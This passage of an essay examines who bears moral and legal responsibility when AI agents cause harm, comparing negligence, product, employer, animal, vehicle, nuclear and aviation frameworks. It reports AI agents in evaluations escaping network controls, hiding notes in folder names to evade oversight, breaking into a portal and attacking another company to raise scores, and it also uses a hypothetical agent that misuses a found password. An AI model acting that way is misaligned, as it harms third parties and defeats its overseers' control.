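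Calling a harm "structural" requires the same care. Competition may explain why a company resumed a test too soon, but managers still chose to resume it. If the company's restraint would only have let a rival take the same risk, that is a reason for regulation, but it only partly excuses the company.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term refers to the front of a modern car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest worker.

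Vasquez fits this description only in part. Prosecutors charged no one else, despite Uber's failings, but she had a brake and a clear duty to watch the road, so she deserved some of the blame. If the outcome was unfair, it was because so little of the blame reached the people who had given her a job that encouraged inattention.

An experiment by Awad and colleagues, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), suggests that this pattern is common. They asked people to judge imaginary cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who did the driving, and a secondary driver, who could take over. Either could be a human or a machine, which gave four possible pairs. The stories also involved two kinds of error:

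- **A bad intervention:** the primary driver was on a safe course, but the secondary driver took over and hit the pedestrian. Only the secondary driver made a mistake.
- **A missed intervention:** the primary driver was about to hit the pedestrian, and the secondary driver failed to step in. Both made mistakes.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame.

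In the Tempe crash, a machine was the primary driver and a human, the secondary driver, failed to intervene. The prosecutions match what participants did, but one case cannot confirm the result, and prosecutors have to apply the law rather than follow their first impressions. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will react too weakly to faults in automated cars, leaving manufacturers with too little pressure to fix them.

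Office workers can end up in a similar position. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes an interview study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee of 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management, all of whom had used an AI system regularly for at least three months. The researchers identified three roles for the AI:

| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
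|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Take the decision and answer for it |
| Arbiter | The AI | Explain and defend its decision to the customer |
| Manager | The AI, by default | Follow its plan or justify departing from it |

The mismatch between control and blame was worst when the AI was an arbiter. For example, a system might reject a loan, and a bank employee would have to tell the customer why. One participant complained that it "kind of leaves us in the dark". Workers wanted reasons they could pass on and a way to report circumstances the system could not account for, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency.

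The study had only 16 participants, whom the researchers chose for contrast, so it can't show how common the problem is. The researchers also did not interview the managers who had bought the systems. Still, the employee at the bank has even less control than Vasquez, who had a brake pedal, because the employee can't stop the decision.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes there may be nobody to blame at all. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this possibility in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

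1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behaviour.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that changes its own behaviour by learning.
3. Such machines will therefore do some things for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Critics reply that the first premise sets too strict a condition for blame. Someone who lets off fireworks in a dry field cannot predict which spark will start a fire or where the fire will spread. She is still to blame, because she could foresee the kind of harm and could have chosen not to light the fireworks. In the same way, people can fairly blame a company for deciding to run an unpredictable system without adequate barriers.

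The July evaluation supports this reply. When it resumed on 7 July, OpenAI staff knew that agents in the same evaluation had recently taken over a server. That was enough for them to know that the agents might try another method, even though probably nobody at OpenAI foresaw that they would rebuild their message board by hiding notes in folder names.

The reply is less convincing when there has been no warning. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open some linked files because it had no internet access, so it tried to get online through the package server. OpenAI had not meant to give it an impossible task. If the attempt had succeeded and harmed someone, OpenAI could have argued more plausibly that it had not foreseen the danger, although it had known for a decade that systems cheat to score well. This excuse gets weaker with each incident a company learns about.

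A gap can also come from the way people organise their work. Matthias requires a responsible person to have both knowledge and control, but one person may have the knowledge and another the control. The team that saw the message board in May had knowledge, while those who restarted the evaluation in July had control. A bank employee who sees that a loan decision is wrong may be unable to change it. Companies can narrow this gap by making sure warnings reach someone who can stop the system, even if the system stays unpredictable.

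The word "autonomy" can hide the human decisions behind the harm. An article on AIhub traces part of the confusion to the word's two meanings. For the philosopher Immanuel Kant, autonomy was the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, and it made them morally responsible. Engineers use the word to mean working without constant direction. An AI agent is autonomous only in the engineers' sense, so it can't take over moral responsibility from anyone else.

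On this evidence, an agent's autonomy mostly moves human responsibility to earlier decisions. In Tempe, Vasquez could have acted in the last few seconds. No OpenAI employee had a similar chance during the Medicare break-in because nobody was watching, so the important decisions were to give the agent internet access and to leave it unsupervised. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, compares such early precautions to a car's seat belts, airbags and brakes, which she says should be in place before the car starts driving.

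Autonomy can still reduce the blame that particular people deserve. If a customer gives a well-tested agent an ordinary task and it breaks into a website, she is less to blame than if she had told it to break in. Much of her responsibility moves to the people who trained and sold the agent, if they had more reason than she did to expect such behaviour.

### "Rogue" agents and mere tools

Calling an AI agent "rogue" suggests a loyal employee who suddenly turned against the company, which draws attention away from whoever gave the agent its task and access. The consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen countered this in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) by pointing out that OpenAI had set the objectives and controlled the safeguards. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) argues that agents act within parameters that people set and have to get right. Nguyen and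 colleagues object to "rogue" for the same reason.

In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) rightly warns that the word "rogue" lets companies escape blame, but also asserts that AI cannot "take independent actions". That is reasonable if it means only that an agent has no moral autonomy, but it is wrong as a description of behaviour. No employee told the July agents to attack Hugging Face or the Medicare agent to get past the portal's restrictions. Higgins adds that the agents do not appear to have been under any restriction against hacking into outside servers. Yet the Medicare portal repeatedly blocked the agent using it, and OpenAI's network controls denied one of the July agents internet access before it found a way around them.

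This second error can lead people to choose the wrong repair. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff patched the package server much as they would have after an ordinary security fault. That would probably have been enough for a tool that had misfired, but these agents were pursuing a goal and found another way out within a day of the restart. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. They are right in the sense that OpenAI regained control later in July by shutting the models down, but patching the server had not been enough.

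An accurate account of what happened in July can avoid both mistakes by including the company's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour. OpenAI ran persistent agents with reduced safeguards, restarted the evaluation after an earlier breach, and did not notice when the agents attacked another company to improve their scores. Blaming the company does not require pretending that the agents were simple tools.

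### What current experts recommend

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who responded, 17% strongly agreed, 55% agreed, 10% were neutral, and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, according to SmarterArticles.

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, who was in the majority, feared that talk of agents "deciding" would help companies and governments avoid responsibility. He summed up the result as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that such governance must fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it could be fine when little was at stake.

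The panel was small and the organisers chose its members, so the percentages are weak evidence of what experts in general think. The statement can also be read in two ways, and someone could reject the first and insist on the second. Treating an agent as an autonomous decision maker could mean holding it responsible in place of people, which would be a mistake. It could also mean planning for the fact that it chooses its own steps, which any competent security team now has to do.

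The organisers recommend naming a human who is accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers who built the agent and the company that uses it. The first is much easier for companies, since they only have to write a name on a form. People who rely on AI tend to feel less responsible for the results, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, which is some reason to name someone. But naming someone without governing the whole system could create another moral crumple zone.

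To avoid this, the company has to give the named person real control. She should be able to see what the agent is doing, refuse it a password, pause it without asking a sales manager, and get an answer when she reports a warning. She also needs enough time to use these powers, which she won't have if she is responsible for 500 agents at once. Anyone at the company who withholds any of this should share the blame for any resulting harm.

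## Choosing the legal comparison: product, employee or animal

Many people may share responsibility for a loss, but a court still has to decide who pays for it. Judges usually start from a category they already know. Nobody has settled which category suits an AI agent, and the choice can shift the entire cost from one company to another.

Suppose a furniture retailer rents an agent from an AI developer and tells it to cut costs. The agent finds an old password for a timber supplier's ordering system, logs in and lowers the prices on the retailer's orders, corrupting the supplier's records in the process. The supplier spends $200,000 rebuilding them and loses $800,000 in sales while its system is down. Nobody at the retailer or the developer told the agent to enter the system or knew that it had. Rules vary between countries and between American states, so a real court could reach a different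 result from those below.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the supplier has to prove that someone owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The supplier could sue the retailer for leaving the agent unsupervised, the developer for releasing an agent that uses other people's passwords, or both.

American courts sometimes test reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the loss it could prevent multiplied by the chance of that loss. Suppose an employee could have approved every login to an outside system for $5,000 a year, and the agent had a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss was $10,000 a year, so the retailer should have paid for the approvals. If the chance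 was 0.1%, the expected loss was $1,000 a year, and the retailer acted reasonably in going without them.

When several parties were careless, many courts divide the loss. A jury might assign 60% of the fault to the retailer, 30% to the developer and 10% to the supplier for failing to cancel the old password. The retailer would pay $600,000, the developer would pay $300,000, and the supplier would bear the remaining $100,000. If the retailer went bankrupt, some states would let the supplier collect the full $900,000 from the developer.

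Negligence law works well for finding the human decisions behind an accident, but it leaves the victim with the loss if everyone was careful and the agent still broke into a system. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, by the lawyer Donald Hawthorne, raises this problem with "negligence theory" because reasonable care may not eliminate the risk to third parties. Negligence is also hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, points out that the developer holds the evidence about a model's design and training.

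### Product liability

If the agent is a product, its developer is like a car manufacturer. Under strict liability, the supplier has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but not that the developer was careless. In many American states, the supplier would also have to describe a reasonable alternative design, such as an agent that stops and asks before using a password it wasn't given. The supplier can sue even though it never bought the agent, just as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes can sue the manufacturer.

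The developer could then owe the whole $1 million, but American product liability generally excludes purely financial losses. If the court treats the corrupted records as property, the supplier can claim the cost of rebuilding them and the lost sales that followed. Otherwise it may get nothing. A similar rule limits many negligence claims.

Courts developed product liability rules for physical goods, and it is still unsettled whether they cover AI. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the court ruled that a chatbot app could be a product and let a claim about its design proceed. The court did not decide whether the app was defective.

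Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin want to remove the doubt with the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, quotes him comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. According to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, the developer would be strictly liable even if it had taken "all possible care". A customer like the retailer would be liable as a developer only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Even then, according to the National Law Review, it could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent.

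Treating the agent as a product makes the company that trained it pay for the harm, and only that company can correct the agent's trained behavior. But much of what an agent can do depends on the passwords, tools and instructions its customer provides. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute addresses this by letting courts divide liability among developers, distributors and the companies that use the AI model. The developer would still count as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the AI model substantially and unforeseeably.

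A contract can still change who pays in the end. If the retailer had agreed to cover the developer's legal losses, the supplier could win its case against the developer, but the retailer would pay the million. The model bill would void such clauses.

### Employers and employees

An employer usually pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. The supplier would have to prove that the employee committed a legal wrong and that it was closely enough connected with the job. If a human purchasing clerk had used the old password to get lower prices, the retailer would probably owe the full $1 million.

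The limits of the rule go back to cases such as *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a cart knocked down a pedestrian in London. The judge explained that a master is liable if his servant takes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "going on a frolic of his own". In 2020 the UK Supreme Court applied the same idea to an employee of the supermarket chain Morrisons who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. It held that Morrisons was not liable because he was pursuing a grudge against the company. By contrast, everything the retailer's agent did served the goal of cutting costs.

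This category fits delegation better than product liability does. The retailer saves money by letting the agent choose its own steps, so it also pays when those steps harm someone. The supplier would not need to know anything about the agent's training.

The employee comparison assumes someone who can break the law. An AI agent is not a legal person, so strictly speaking it has committed no wrong for which the retailer could be liable. Lawmakers or judges would have to create a rule that treats its actions as a person's for this purpose. Employees also differ from agents because fear of dismissal or prison may restrain them, and because one clerk's faults are not shared by thousands of copies.

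### Keepers and animals

Animals choose their own actions and cannot be sued, so the law makes their keepers pay. England's Animals Act 1971 has different rules for different animals, and the retailer's position would depend on which of them the agent resembled:

- **A tiger:** the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species pays for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. The retailer would owe $1 million.
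- **A dog:** the victim usually has to prove that the keeper knew about the trait that made this animal dangerous. The supplier would need evidence that the retailer knew the agent used passwords it found.
- **A straying cow:** the owner generally pays for damage to a neighbour's land or property without any proof of carelessness. The retailer would pay because its agent had entered the supplier's system.

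The cow is the closest match, because the rule concerns an animal that crosses a boundary while looking for something it wants. But a cow has one obvious owner, whereas the agent follows the retailer's instructions and runs on the developer's computers, and either company could stop it. The rule about dogs also works differently for software. A developer that has seen one copy of an agent misuse a password has good reason to suspect every copy, whereas one spaniel's bite is little evidence about other spaniels.

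Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, based their "canine agentic framework" on medieval English animal law. Farrar (2026) writes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that people at that time considered most dogs safe, regulated dangerous ones through their owners, tolerated wild foxes and killed wolves. The researchers sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be held responsible for them.

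| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which wrongly told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

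The retailer's agent would count as a pit bull. Farrar treats the July attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but the pit bull category fits better. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had not noticed that the agents could get out, but it told Hugging Face about its involvement on the day it found the evidence.

The wolf category is useful because it covers cases where there is nobody to sue. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman makes a similar distinction in *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* (2026). He thinks the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes but finds harder questions where delegation becomes loss of control. In the example, the supplier can choose between two companies it can name. If the agent had copied itself onto rented computers and kept breaking into suppliers' systems after the retailer cancelled its subscription, the supplier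 might find nobody who could stop it, and choosing the right category would not help.

### What car law has already decided

Courts have more experience dividing responsibility between people and driving software. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but McGee was supposed to watch the road. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

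In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Model S crash, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). The jury assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the victims.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses, all parties | About $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of the compensation | About $43 million |
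| Punitive damages against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | About $243 million |

The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026 (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. Applying that cap to Tesla's share would reduce the total to about $172 million. Tesla has been settling other cases, including one over a 2023 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine and the Tesla's driver died.

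The jury blamed McGee most but still held the manufacturer responsible, which nobody did in the criminal proceedings over the Tempe crash. If a court divided the blame in the same proportions, the developer of the retailer's agent would owe $330,000 in compensation. More than four-fifths of the award against Tesla was punishment for its conduct, so the total a developer owed could also depend heavily on what it knew and what it told customers. The Tesla verdict is under appeal and does not bind a court dealing with AI agents.

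Britain has decided more of this in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can count as self-driving only after a regulator authorises it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, has to take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving that happens while the system is in control. That person still has to insure the car and take over when the system gives enough warning.

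This removes one of the moral crumple zones described earlier, but only for systems the regulator considers safe without a person watching. A test operator like Vasquez would keep her duties. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

A victim can be compensated before anyone settles who was responsible. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A similar rule for AI agents would get the supplier its $1 million quickly and leave the retailer, the developer and their insurers to argue over who should bear the loss. Agents currently lack the compulsory insurance and registration this would require. The registration would link each agent to a company, as a number plate links a car to whoever registered it.

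### The American position on AI agents

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he objected to the idea that they have "wills and desires of their own" and said, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*). The FTC has since opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

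Ferguson is right that a company should not escape liability by blaming its software. But a person who swings a hammer chooses where it lands, whereas the retailer chose only the goal, and the developer chose neither the goal nor the target. Ferguson's comparison makes some human responsible without helping a court decide between the two companies.

The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to look for dangers no regulator has thought of. But lawsuits are slow. The jury in the Tesla case gave its verdict more than six years after the crash.

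The legal experts in Stanciuc's report doubt that current law is enough. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer, and in the example no human did. Stanciuc also cites Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that an agent's behaviour could be criminal by human standards and still leave nobody liable. This is a gap in hacking law, but the supplier could still try a negligence claim.

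Under a California law known as AB 316, neither company could defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. But according to the website Humanoid Liability, they could still argue that they took ordinary care or could not have foreseen the harm, so the supplier could still lose.

Several proposals in Congress would go further:

- Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they had failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
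- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The developer would owe the supplier compensation even if it had taken reasonable care.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That describes the supplier's case almost exactly.

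The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a minimum that states could strengthen. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. All three proposals move the cost towards the developer, which gives the company that trains the agent a strong reason to make it safer. A retailer that had nothing to pay would have less reason to withhold a password or check the agent's work.

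### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Injured people do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when judging whether it was defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that its own updates introduced.

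These rules remove several objections to treating an agent as a product, but they would not help the timber supplier. Only human beings can claim, and only for injury and for damage to property or data outside their professional life. If the agent had also erased family photographs from the home computer of the supplier's owner, she could claim the cost of recovering them, but her company would have to sue for its $1 million under the national law of a member state.

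The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. One subject of the debate is harm during testing, which the product directive fits poorly because an internal model like the one in the Medicare break-in may never reach the market.

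### Licences from nuclear power, investigations from aviation

Liability rules take effect after a loss, but people who compare AI with nuclear power usually want companies to get permission first. An American company cannot run a reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has examined the design and granted a licence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would similarly require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

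Licensing models only on release would not have covered the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, because both involved models that OpenAI was running internally. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well. Under either kind of approval, regulators could not know which passwords a retailer would later leave where the agent could find them.

The comparison with reactors is limited because a reactor stays in one place and needs fuel that governments track, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Engineers also understand how a reactor core overheats far better than they understand how a model will behave in a new situation. The comparison suits a small number of very capable models better than the millions of everyday tasks that agents do. Similarly, a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would declare frontier AI development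 an abnormally dangerous activity, with strict liability for catastrophic harm, but would exempt models built for a single task in a constrained setting.

Aviation adds a way of learning from accidents. Under international rules, crash investigators look for causes to prevent another crash and do not assign blame. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash. Pilots in the United States can also report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties for unintentional mistakes.

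Car investigations show how much good records can matter in deciding who pays. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In the supplier's case, similar records could show whether the agent used the password because the retailer's instructions encouraged it to or because of its training.

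Companies can destroy such evidence unintentionally, as OpenAI did when it wiped the agents' messages while rebuilding its package server in July. A bill described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records, including model weights, for investigators.

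However, a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to tell investigators as little as possible. American law reduces this problem in transport by keeping the NTSB's reports out of damages cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a broader bargain, in which companies get immunity from liability in return for outside audits and openness. Full immunity for both companies would leave the supplier to bear its own $1 million loss. Aviation's narrower protection, which covers reports but still lets the victim sue, seems the better model. It would need adapting for break-ins that nobody notices.

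### Losses too large for anyone to pay

Every rule so far depends on the losing company being able to pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 million. If it thought only about its finances, it would refuse to spend $2 million on a precaution that would save society $100 million on average.

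Compulsory insurance helps with losses that insurers can cover, and the nuclear industry shows how far it can be extended. American nuclear plant operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, the law limits their liability, and Congress has to decide what to do about any further losses. AI developers could set up a similar fund, which would give each a financial interest in the others' safety. But one bad update to a widely used agent could harm many customers on the same day, and they would all claim from the fund at once.

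Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in cases with smaller losses, to make companies pay for the catastrophes they risked. Suppose one in 1,000 runs of an agent leads to a $1 million loss like the supplier's, and one in a billion leads to a $1 trillion catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe adds an expected cost of $1,000 per run. Since only one run in 1,000 leads to a lawsuit, the court would have to add $1 million to each award to make the developer bear that cost.

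The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion chance. The method also works only if smaller failures come before the catastrophe and people trace them to the developer. No award can compensate people after a disaster that has killed them or closed the courts. For risks of that size, there is a stronger case for licences, inspections and the power to refuse permission, which nuclear regulators use before anything goes wrong.

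### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Who would pay the supplier | What it gets right | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless person | Whoever failed to take reasonable care, in shares | Follows the human decisions behind the loss | Harm that remains when everyone is careful |
| Defective product | The developer | The developer shaped the agent's habits and can correct them | The customer's instructions and passwords; many purely financial losses |
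| Employee | The retailer | A business that delegates a job pays for how the agent does it | An agent cannot commit a legal wrong or fear punishment, and its copies share its faults |
| Animal | The keeper | Something can choose its own actions without being responsible for them | An agent may have two keepers, or none that anyone can find |
| Self-driving car, under British law | An insurer, which can then recover the money | Quick payment, and a named company behind the system | Agents have no compulsory insurance, number plate or fixed set of controls |
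| Nuclear power | The operator's insurance, then a shared fund | Permission before use, and a plan for very large losses | Software is easy to copy, and its failures are harder to predict |
| Aviation | Whoever loses a separate lawsuit | Preserved records and investigation without blame | Many agent failures go unnoticed |
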